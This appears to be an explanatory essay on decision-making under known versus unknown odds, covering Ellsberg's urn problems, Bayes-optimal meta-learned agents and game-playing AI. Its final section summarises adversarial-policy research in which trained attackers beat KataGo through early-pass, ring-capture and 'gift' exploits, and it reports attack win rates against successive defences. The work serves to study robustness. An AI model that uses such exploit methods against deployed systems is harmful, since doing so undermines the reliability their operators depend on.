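# Do agents trained where probabilities are known mishandle genuine ambiguity?

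## Known odds, unknown odds and the Ellsberg choices

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. It separates two kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, the chooser knows the probability of each outcome, as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel. Under ambiguity, the chooser does not know the probabilities, and the evidence does not determine them.

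The difference between known and unknown odds matters for artificial agents because many of them learn in settings where the odds are known, such as backgammon or a driving simulator. They may then face events in a market or on a street for which nobody can supply odds. Whether habits formed in training do harm there depends on the agent and on what counts as harm. Research on people offers a useful comparison, since economists and psychologists have studied for more than sixty years how people choose between known and unknown odds.

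### Risk and ambiguity

The modern form of the distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight, who described three ways of arriving at a probability in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). The first is to reason it out. Each face of a perfect die has one chance in six, and there is no need to check by throwing it a few hundred thousand times. The second is to count similar cases. Nobody can calculate the chance of a house fire from first principles, but an insurer can count how many similar houses burned. The third is to estimate by judgement, when there is no good class of similar cases to count. Knight thought most real decisions rest on such estimates.

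Knight cared about the difference between known and unknown odds because it affects business. A champagne maker cannot predict which bottles will burst, but a steady share of them do, so the breakage becomes a fixed cost like wages. Knight concluded that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. "Knightian uncertainty" is therefore a synonym for ambiguity.

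*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of unknown odds, which is whether the US president will be a Democrat in six years' time. One informed person might put the probability at 40 per cent and another at 60, and neither could show that the other had miscalculated.

Ambiguity in this sense is easy to confuse with unclear wording and with distribution shift. "Put the cup by the plate near the window" is unclear because it has two readings, and asking the speaker settles which one is meant. An urn of unknown contents stays ambiguous however clearly someone describes it. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. If a casino swaps a fair die for a loaded one and publishes the bias, the odds have shifted but everyone knows them. A forecaster who has always worked on one-off political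 questions faces ambiguity again with the next one, though her work has not changed. Distribution shift and ambiguity often occur together, because usually nobody has data on how often each outcome occurs in a new situation.

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) use "Knightian uncertainty" more broadly, to mean roughly "unknown unknowns", events that nobody thought to list. That is a harder condition than not knowing the mix of colours in an urn, where the possible outcomes are all known and only their chances are missing.

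Lehman and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman, who rejected the distinction between known and unknown odds because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. His remark has a serious theory behind it.

### Savage's rule

The theory is subjective expected utility, which the statistician L. J. Savage set out in 1954. The chooser gives every event a probability of her own, with the probabilities adding up to one, and gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. For each option she multiplies utility by probability, event by event, and adds up:

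expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

She then takes the option with the highest total. Savage proved that a person whose choices obey a short list of postulates acts as if she were doing this arithmetic, even if she never does it consciously, so an observer could infer her probabilities from her bets. If she would rather have a prize depend on rain tomorrow than on a fair coin landing heads, she must think the probability of rain is above one half. On this view, the uncertainty Knight called unmeasurable can be measured.

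The sure-thing principle, a central postulate, holds that if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. The shared payment arrives only if the event happens, and then it is the same whichever option was chosen.

### Ellsberg's two problems

Friedman's claim that people choose "as if" they assigned probabilities to events can be tested, because no such probabilities can be inferred from choices that violate Savage's postulates. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people violate these postulates and do not wish to obey them.

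The simpler one uses two urns. The first holds 100 balls, red and black, in a proportion the chooser does not know at all. The second holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. A winning draw pays 100 dollars and a losing draw pays nothing. Asked to bet on a colour within either urn, people typically do not care which colour they get. Asked which urn they would rather draw from when betting on red, most pick the counted urn. They also pick the counted urn when betting on black. Let r be the probability such a person assigns to red in the unknown urn:

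- Counted urn preferred for red: 1/2 > r.
- Counted urn preferred for black: 1/2 > 1 − r, so r > 1/2.

No value of r satisfies both lines. A small minority prefers the unknown urn both times, which leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed. Only indifference between the urns is consistent, with r equal to one half. People are somewhat less reluctant to use the unknown urn if they first draw a small sample from it, say one red ball and one black, but Ellsberg reports that the pattern persists.

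Knight had considered nearly the same urn forty years before Ellsberg, but he wrongly predicted how people would bet. He thought that someone forced to bet without knowing the proportions would have to act as though the chances were equal. If he had been right, his distinction between risk and uncertainty would have made little difference to how people act.

The second problem puts everything in one urn and aims directly at the sure-thing principle. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportion. The payments, in dollars, are these:

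| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 | exactly 2/3 |

A very common answer is to prefer I to II, and IV to III. Write R, B and Y for the chooser's probabilities of the three colours:

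- I over II: R > B.
- IV over III: B + Y > R + Y, so B > R.

Again, no assignment of probabilities fits the choices. The table also shows where they violate the sure-thing principle. Without the yellow column, bet III is identical to bet I, and bet IV to bet II. Yellow pays the same in bets I and II, and the same in bets III and IV, so it should not affect either choice. Yet the preference reverses when yellow's payoff changes between the two pairs.

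Risk aversion cannot reconcile these choices with a single set of probabilities. All four bets have the same two outcomes, so any utility function that ranks 100 dollars above nothing gives the same contradiction. Suspicion could in principle explain the choices. Someone who believes the experimenter will refill the urn to spite each bet holds different probabilities at each question, so the contradiction no longer follows. Careful experiments therefore try to show participants that nobody is rigging the draw.

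Ellsberg argued that people respond to the prizes, their likelihoods, and the quality of the information behind those likelihoods, which depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is, and whether its sources agree. He used the term ambiguity for problems with this quality, and expected ambiguity to be high for research and development, a new president, or an unfamiliar opponent's tactics. Theorists have since built decision rules that permit the Ellsberg choices. The most famous is maxmin expected utility, which ranks each option by its expected utility under the prior least favourable to it.

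Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting the questions to colleagues and letting them think, so it shows little about how common the pattern is. Some, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, stuck to the axioms. Others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. Savage himself broke them and wished to persist after reflection, at least when Ellsberg last asked him. That is awkward for his defense of the theory as a standard reasonable people would want to meet.

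### How far people really depart from expected utility

In laboratory versions of the three-colour urn, most people have generally made the choices Ellsberg predicted, but the finding is fragile. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reviews studies in which people lean towards the ambiguous option when the bets involve losses, and others in which ambiguity aversion weakens when people have no known-odds bet for comparison.

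In their own experiment, they used decks of cards and varied the share of red until each subject was indifferent, once between the first pair of bets and once between the second. Someone who obeys the sure-thing principle should become indifferent at the same share both times, and if they also treat the two unknown colours as equally likely, that share should be one third. The experimenters were surprised to find that this last rule predicted behaviour substantially better than its rivals, and that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect.

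A larger comparison points to a mixed population. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) compared 154 people choosing under ambiguity with 168 choosing under risk. Each person divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, knowing that only one account would pay out. In the risk experiment, subjects knew that each account had a one-third chance. In the ambiguity experiment, they knew only that one account had a one-third chance and that the other two chances added up to two thirds. Prices changed every round. Subjects could avoid ambiguity entirely by holding equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown odds.

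Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over 50 rounds, so the researchers scored each person by how far they had to shrink the budgets before the choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.95 means that inconsistency wasted at most 5 per cent of the budget. People were not detectably less consistent when the odds were unknown. The distributions of scores for expected utility did not differ significantly between ambiguity and risk (p = 0.23), and neither did those for the more basic requirement that choices maximise some utility function (p = 0.43).

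Ambiguity did change how subjects departed from expected utility. Under ambiguity, 28.6 per cent of them scored above 0.9 on subjective expected utility, compared with 68.2 per cent when the theory allowed several priors. A looser theory always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated subjects who depart from a single prior at random. The extra priors improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated ones, which suggests genuine sensitivity to ambiguity. People seem to depart from expected utility by about the same amount whether or not the odds are known, but more of the departure is systematic under ambiguity.

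The average subject was only mildly ambiguity-averse. One simple ambiguity-sensitive model was the better fit for 42.9 per cent of subjects, and a model with a single fixed probability for each account was the better fit for 44.8 per cent. The two experiments used different people, so comparing them cannot show how any one person's choices change when the odds are unknown. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that an agent must avoid unknown odds to choose as people do.

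### What a learning agent computes

Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards and adjust. They learn a policy, a rule that takes the current situation and returns either an action or a probability for each available action.

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each next state) and rewards. In backgammon against a fixed opponent, a state is a board position with a roll of the dice, the actions are the legal moves, the dice and the opponent's habits determine the transition probabilities, and the reward is for winning. The return is the total reward over a run of play, often with later rewards counting for less, and the expected return is its average over all possible runs, weighted by their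 probability. As Lehman and colleagues point out, the standard formalism assumes that the agent will act in the same world it trained in.

An agent that does not know which MDP it is in can hold a prior, which gives each candidate MDP a probability before any evidence comes in. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' account, a Bayes-optimal agent works out an option's expected reward under each candidate and averages the results, weighted by the prior.

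Suppose the agent's prior for the three-colour urn gives equal weight to every possible number of black balls from 0 to 60. The average is 30, so a bet on black is worth 30/90 of 100 dollars, about 33 dollars, the same as a bet on red. The agent is indifferent between I and II, and between III and IV. A prior tilted towards yellow would make it choose I and then III, but no prior makes it choose I and then IV. Such an agent is ambiguity-neutral, meaning that for a single bet it values a one-third chance the same whether the figure comes from averaging over unknown proportions or from counting the balls.

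### Four ways to mishandle ambiguity

Savage would have seen nothing wrong with that agent. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that it lacks something, since sensitivity to ambiguity may help where safety is at stake. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "mishandle", which has at least four senses.

An agent's choices are incoherent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or if it reverses its choice when someone rewords the same bet. The Ellsberg pattern is a poor example of incoherence. It violates Savage's sure-thing principle, but Dembo and colleagues show that a version of it with budgets is consistent with maximising one stable utility function, provided the function can draw on several priors. Violating the principle is therefore weaker evidence of confusion than reversing a choice when the bet is reworded.

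A coherent agent can still suffer a large worst-case loss. The ambiguity-neutral agent above is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If the urn holds no black balls, a bet on black cannot win, while a bet on red still has a one in three chance. This indifference matters little when the prize is 100 dollars, but it would matter much more in an agent that sets drug doses. We would judge that agent by how it performs under the least favourable odds that the evidence allows.

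An agent is falsely confident if it treats an estimate as a known probability, and so stops looking for evidence or fails to warn the person relying on it. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls. An agent that has drawn one red and one black ball can sensibly estimate that half are red, while an agent that has counted 50 of each knows it. Further draws should change the first agent's estimate but not the second agent's answer. Holding a prior does not by itself cause false confidence. A Bayesian agent with a broad prior will keep revising its estimate, but one whose prior nearly rules out the truth may act confidently for a long time.

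Caution about unknown odds can do more harm than good. Suppose the agent may bet on either colour in the unknown two-colour urn and picks the colour by tossing a fair coin. If the share of red is r, its chance of winning is ½r + ½(1 − r), which is one half whatever the urn contains. An agent that turns this bet down for a counted urn with 40 winning balls in 100 lowers its chance of winning by ten percentage points and gets no protection in return. Ellsberg knew of the coin trick and worded his questions so that nobody could choose both colour and urn. Excessive caution is harder to spot outside the laboratory, because an agent that declines every unfamiliar job will have an excellent worst-case record wherever declining is safe. A fair evaluation should therefore also count how many jobs the agent takes on.

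## What training on known odds teaches an agent

A simulator always runs on known odds, because someone has to program how often each event happens. To train an agent to cope with many coins, mazes or markets, a designer writes down a range of tasks with a probability for each, and the agent practises on tasks drawn at random from that range. In this kind of training, called meta-learning, the agent learns a way of exploring mazes instead of memorising one maze. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that such training, if it succeeds completely, produces a Bayes-optimal agent, even if nobody set out to build one.

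### From average reward to a single set of odds

Each practice episode goes like this:

1. The simulator draws a hidden parameter θ, such as the bias of a coin, from a distribution p(θ) that the designer chose.
2. The agent acts and observes the results. Their probabilities depend on θ, but the agent never observes θ itself.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its reward, averaged over many episodes, goes up.

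Suppose the agent has reached some history h, meaning everything it has done and observed in the episode so far. Many practice episodes pass through that same history. They come from different values of θ, and the values that make h likely turn up more often among them. Bayes' rule gives their shares, p(θ | h). The agent cannot tell these episodes apart, so the best it can do is to choose the action a with the highest average reward across all of them:

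Q(h, a) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) · Σ_o p(o | θ, h, a) · r(o)

Here o is an outcome and r(o) is its reward. Before the last step of an episode, r(o) must also include the value of playing optimally from then on. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the agent, because the practice episodes already occur in the right proportions.

Take coins whose chance of winning is uniform between 0 and 1, and an agent that has seen 3 wins in 4 tosses. Among all practice episodes that begin this way, the share in which the next toss wins is

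∫ θ · θ³(1 − θ) dθ ÷ ∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = (1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 4/6.

The general rule is (wins + 1)/(tosses + 2). For a single bet, the agent values this coin exactly as it would value an urn with 4 winning balls out of 6. This is ambiguity neutrality, and it is correct inside the simulator, where the biases come from a uniform distribution and anyone could check the 4/6 frequency.

The agent might then be given a coin from a conjuror's pocket. Nobody drew this coin's bias from a uniform distribution, and nobody knows what distribution would be appropriate. But three wins in four tosses look the same as they did in training, so the agent still acts as if the chance of a win is 4/6. Another designer might have trained an agent on coins that are mostly close to fair, with a prior equivalent to the uniform one plus 49 wins and 49 losses. That agent would put the chance at 53/104, or about 0.51. Both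 agents are Bayes-optimal for their own training, and the four tosses cannot show which is right about the conjuror's coin.

An ambiguity-neutral agent can still value learning. Suppose one slot machine pays out half the time, and another has an unknown payout rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With one pull left, the machines are worth the same. With two pulls left, the agent should start with the unknown machine. Half the time it wins and stays, with a 2/3 chance of winning again; otherwise it switches to the known machine. That gives 1/2 + 7/12, or about 1.08 expected wins, compared with 1 from using the known machine twice. So a Bayes-optimal agent can prefer unknown odds, the reverse of the usual Ellsberg choice. This is sensible when a bad pull wastes only one turn, but an agent that never encountered a ruinous machine in training has no reason to avoid one.

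### How close real networks come

The derivation describes perfect training. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested what happens in practice in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained small neural networks with memory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal answer. Ten were prediction tasks, including predicting tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases, and four involved choosing between two slot machines. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

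The networks resembled Bayes-optimal agents in their memory as well as their behaviour. A Bayes-optimal coin predictor needs to remember only the number of wins and losses. Mikulik and colleagues could largely translate the networks' memory states into such summaries, though the networks probably also stored unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses.

These tasks were easy and were chosen because the exact answer was available. Mikulik and colleagues say their result requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and training that reaches it. Either condition can fail on harder problems. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL², a well-known method of this kind, improves slightly at first on simulated locomotion and on the MetaWorld benchmark, then hardly learns anything more. The training objective rewards Bayes-optimality, but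 a complex agent may not achieve it. Falling short does not make an agent ambiguity-averse, because average reward gives no bonus for choosing an urn with known contents over one with unknown contents and the same average value.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Bayesian learning has a reassuring property when the process generating the data is one of the hypotheses the agent considers. This condition is called realizability. If it holds, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities, and Ortega and colleagues give a limit on how much the agent loses along the way. Penalise each prediction by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave to what then happened. Compared with a predictor that knew the true hypothesis θ* from the start, the agent's total extra penalty is at most

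log₂(1/p(θ*)) bits.

If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the agent's extra prediction loss over its whole life is at most about 10 bits. For a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, and for a weight of zero it is infinite. An agent can therefore learn an unlikely truth with little loss, provided that only prediction errors matter. An agent that stakes everything on its third prediction may be ruined before it can correct its beliefs.

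Suppose half the coins in training win 30 per cent of the time and half win 70 per cent, and the agent then meets a fair coin. After 100 tosses it has seen 55 wins and 45 losses, an ordinary result for a fair coin. But that result is about 4,800 times as likely with a 70 per cent coin as with a 30 per cent coin, so the agent becomes almost certain that it has a 70 per cent coin. It will pay up to 70 cents for a bet worth 50 cents. After more losses, it may become just as certain that it has a 30 per cent coin. More data does not help, because the agent considers only the two kinds of coin it met in training.

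A broader prior would fix this particular problem. The uniform prior includes every possible bias, and an agent trained on it would settle near one half. But this prior still assumes that every toss has the same bias. If the conjuror's assistant swaps the coin whenever the agent raises its stake, the uniform prior doesn't cover what is happening either. Ortega and colleagues warn more generally that strategies trained on average loss are brittle when the model is uncertain, and say that an agent trained on an imperfect simulator ought to explore the real world cautiously.

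### Games against an opponent

The assistant who swaps the coins is an opponent, and an agent can prepare for an opponent without averaging. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that game theory assigns probabilities to chance events but only preferences to players, so they class uncertainty about another player's choices as ambiguity.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In these games an equilibrium strategy also solves

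max over π of min over σ of E[R(π, σ)],

where π is the player's strategy, σ the opponent's and R the player's winnings. The expectation covers dice, cards and deliberate randomising. The player takes an average over chance, whose odds the rules fix, and assumes the worst about the opponent, for whom it needs no odds at all.

For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with probability one third will average zero points per round whatever the opponent does. If an agent instead trains against a fixed pool of opponents who play rock 40 per cent of the time and the other moves 30 per cent each, its best reply is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.1 points per round. An opponent who notices this can switch to scissors and win every round.

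The way an agent trains in games therefore matters. Practising against a fixed pool of opponents teaches it to average over that pool. An algorithm that converges on equilibrium gives it a guarantee against opponents it has never met, which reflects the same kind of pessimism as maxmin expected utility. Self-play does not automatically provide this guarantee. If each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player only learns to beat the last, the versions will cycle through paper, scissors and rock forever.

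The guarantee weakens once there is a third player. Suppose three people each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them a dollar; if all three match, nobody pays. When everyone tosses a fair coin, the game is in equilibrium and each player breaks even on average. But if two players secretly agree to show the same face, the third will be the odd one out half the time and lose an average of one dollar per round. The equilibrium strategy protects each player against a change by one other player, but not against two acting together.

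An equilibrium covers only the moves in the game it was computed for. In poker, it holds against any legal play but not against a marked deck. Trained agents may fall short of the equilibrium even under the original rules, as some very strong Go programs have against unusual opponents.

In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) want researchers to build games with unreliable rules. They define these as games in which the transitions, the rewards, and the available actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. In chess, for example, rooks might start moving like bishops halfway through a game. They propose testing a chess agent first on variants such as Chess 960, which shuffles the starting position, and then on entirely different games such as poker and backgammon. The agent would get perhaps five to ten demonstration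 games and no model of the new rules to use for searching ahead.

This would be a hard test of adaptation, but only partly a test of how an agent handles ambiguity. Chess 960 has 960 known starting positions, and an agent can practise on all of them. The move to poker is more demanding, but developers can train on that too once the organisers publish their list of games. An agent might also fail because it is slow to work out how the new rook moves, which would reveal little about how it handles odds that nobody can supply.

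### The case against the formalism

Lehman and colleagues think the problem is in the basic mathematics of reinforcement learning, not just the choice of games. They argue that this mathematics leaves out Knightian uncertainty, a term they use broadly to mean unknown unknowns.

Lehman and colleagues' most direct complaint is that the standard mathematical formalism treats the world as fixed. Someone who learned to drive in the United States can usually manage in Britain, if nervously, but in early 2025 they thought it far-fetched that a driving policy trained only on American roads could do the same. The formalism gives no reason to prepare an agent for British roads, because an agent that is optimal on American roads has already met its objective.

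They also object to discounting. The usual objective multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below one. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 500 steps away counts for less than one per cent as much as the same disaster now. Some algorithms maximise average reward over time instead, but they often rely on the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake.

Training is also usually split into separate episodes, and the environment resets after each one. A simulated robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly faster does no worse in the next episode, which starts with new motors, but a real robot has to keep using the worn ones.

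Lastly, the experimenter decides what counts as a risk. Researchers can train an agent to avoid variable rewards or prepare for bad cases, but they must still choose the reward function, the measure of risk and the range of environments. Lehman and colleagues worry that optimising against a list of anticipated dangers can leave an agent more exposed to dangers that aren't on the list. For example, an aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination does slightly better on every normal flight, but has no reserve if something unexpected happens. They add that companies deploy many copies of the same policy, so hundreds of cars could fail in the same unusual weather on the same day.

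They offer biological evolution as a contrast. It has no theory of risk but keeps producing varied organisms and eliminating those that fail. For example, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast water in the 1980s and spread rapidly, though they had not evolved there.

Not all four complaints are about unknown odds. Discounting would make an agent neglect the distant future even if it knew every probability exactly, and the worn-out motors are a predictable harm that the designer left out. The assumption of a fixed world concerns distribution shift. The argument about experimenter-defined risk comes closest to ambiguity, but the field has models in which transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain limits. Lehman and colleagues mention one such model and reply that a person still has to set the limits. That reply is fair for events nobody imagined,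 but less fair for an urn whose possible contents everybody can list.

Their evolutionary example is also a problem for their argument. If a process with no concept of uncertainty can produce animals that cope with it, then a training objective that omits uncertainty might produce agents that cope with it too, so the omission doesn't settle what a trained agent can do. But evolution got its results by letting most lineages die out, and a hospital with one dosing system can't discard failures that way.

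Lehman and colleagues also apply their argument to language models, though they accept that these are immensely useful in the open world. They attribute this usefulness to very broad training data and a surprising ability to generalise from it, so that most everyday requests resemble something in that data. They expect problems with requests that are unlike anything in it. Developers often refine language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. An original solution may be so unlike the answers people rated that the second model scores it badly. Lehman and colleagues see finding and patching failures as just another round of anticipating problems and training on them.

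They do allow that language models might escape some of these limits. The training text probably includes Knight's work and many examples of people reasoning about an uncertain future, so a suitable prompt might bring out some of that knowledge. They leave this for experiments to test.

### Can scale and variety fill the gap?

The argument that larger models trained on more data will cope with more surprises has grown stronger since Lehman and colleagues wrote. They cited ARC, a set of puzzles designed so that training data would be of little help, as a test that language models had until recently failed. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, describes a harder version, on which OpenAI's o3 then scored 3 per cent. Later models have scored far higher, so unfamiliar puzzles are no longer a reliable weakness. But an ARC puzzle has a right answer that a few examples are meant to determine,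 so a high score is not evidence about situations where the examples leave the odds unknown.

Lehman and colleagues anticipated the suggestion that meta-learning might be enough. They argue that it moves the problem up a level, because a researcher must list the possible tasks instead of the possible situations. The ideal agent works out which familiar task it has been given and applies a solution it already knows. The derivation above supports their view, provided that training reaches the Bayes-optimal policy.

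Agents sometimes don't learn the odds they were trained on, and do better on new tasks as a result. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a linear rule from up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 different rules in training, the networks behaved like a Bayesian who believed that only those rules existed, and did badly on new ones. With more rules, they began to beat that Bayesian on new tasks but did slightly worse on the old ones. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, further training on the same rules made the networks better at new ones.

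Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, made the test stricter by keeping a whole region of rules out of training. They represented each rule as a point on a ten-dimensional sphere and trained transformers only on points within a certain angle of one pole. When the true rule lies outside that region, a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers only the region can at best choose the nearest point inside it. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, the transformers did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole.

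This does depart from the theory, but less than it may sound, because in ten dimensions a cap of 120 degrees already covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface. But Goddard and colleagues also saw some success outside the training region with caps as small as 45 degrees, which cover less than one per cent. The main experiments all used linear rules, so the networks only had to extend a familiar kind of task.

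The improvement is also not always permanent. In one experiment in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), transformers were trained to predict the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. Networks trained on few urns made predictions as if no others existed, while those trained on many made predictions as if any mixture of balls was possible. With an intermediate number, the networks first learned the general approach, but with further training they moved back towards treating the urns they had memorised as the only ones.

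The general approach in that experiment amounts to counting the balls of each type, adding one to every count and dividing by the new total. With two types of ball, this is the (wins + 1)/(tosses + 2) rule from the coin example. Varied training corrected the misspecified prior by replacing a narrow prior with a broad one, but the network still had a single prior and treated its estimate as it would a known probability. The same is true of the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, where the networks came to match the Bayesian answer for a prior covering all linear rules. Varied training can greatly reduce the harm from false hypotheses without making an agent sensitive to ambiguity.

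### Friedman's answer

If, as Friedman held, we may treat people as assigning a probability to every conceivable event, we can treat agents the same way, and a broad prior is all they need. Lehman and colleagues reply by quoting the economists John Kay and Mervyn King on predicting inventions: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." An agent could set aside some probability for "something else", but that would not help it much in choosing an action, because it could not tell from that label what each action would lead to.

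The best response on Friedman's side is a prior so broad that it leaves out almost nothing. Ortega and colleagues describe one, named after Ray Solomonoff, that covers every sequence a computer program can produce. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations get more weight. After 1, 2, 3, 4 the prior favours 5, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers gives 29. By the limit given earlier, if the true program is n bits long, learning it adds at most n bits of loss.

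No computer can calculate this prior exactly, so any real agent has to approximate it, and the approximation may leave out what actually happens. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. This choice matters less as data accumulate, but it can still matter a great deal after four tosses of the conjuror's coin. Friedman could rightly insist that each agent has a probability for the fifth toss. But one agent acts on 0.67 and the other on 0.51, entirely because of what their designers put into the simulator.

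## How game-trained agents behave when rules or opponents change

In theory, an agent trained in a simulator keeps acting on the simulator's odds wherever it is used. Games are convenient for studying the effects because researchers can change only the opponent or a rule and count how often the agent still wins. They have done this most thoroughly with Go.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. KataGo also searches ahead before each move. The usual measure of this search is "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

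Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not come to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

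The first adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, would pass while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games this way, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

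Another adversary, trained against the patched program, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. It plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

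KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the ring was captured. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. It worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with against anyone.

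### Repairs and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to counter the ring attack by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits. After further training, though, the adversary was winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

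Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks, which had trained on many more rings, and tried two other defences. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second concerned KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might misjudge large groups, so the team trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

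Newly trained attackers got through every time. The first three rows below come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
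| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Final attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
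| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. It can't, because the recapture would repeat an earlier position and Go forbids that. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids.

The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack, and stopping any one fixed attack took little. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But the resistance did not generalise. Changing the shape of the stones inside the ring, which makes little difference to a human defender, was enough to beat the network again. The final attacker had used only 26 per cent as much computing power as the defender.

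KataGo's main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than the old ones, according to updates on the KataGo training site. The new networks may still have the weakness despite their greater strength, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to rings, though they said a much deeper transformer might do better.

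*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game he used a long opening sequence to shrink the space left to fight over, then protected his lead and won by four and a half points. He won through ordinary good play with a handicap rather than another exploit, so the result has little bearing on whether KataGo still misjudges rings.

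### Was this a failure to handle ambiguity?

Nothing in Go is random and both players see the whole board, so the opponent's choices were the only source of ambiguity for KataGo. An equilibrium strategy handles that ambiguity without assigning probabilities to the opponent's moves, and idealised forms of self-play converge on such a strategy. KataGo had not reached one. It misjudged whether a ring of stones would survive, a question with a definite answer that amateurs can learn to find.

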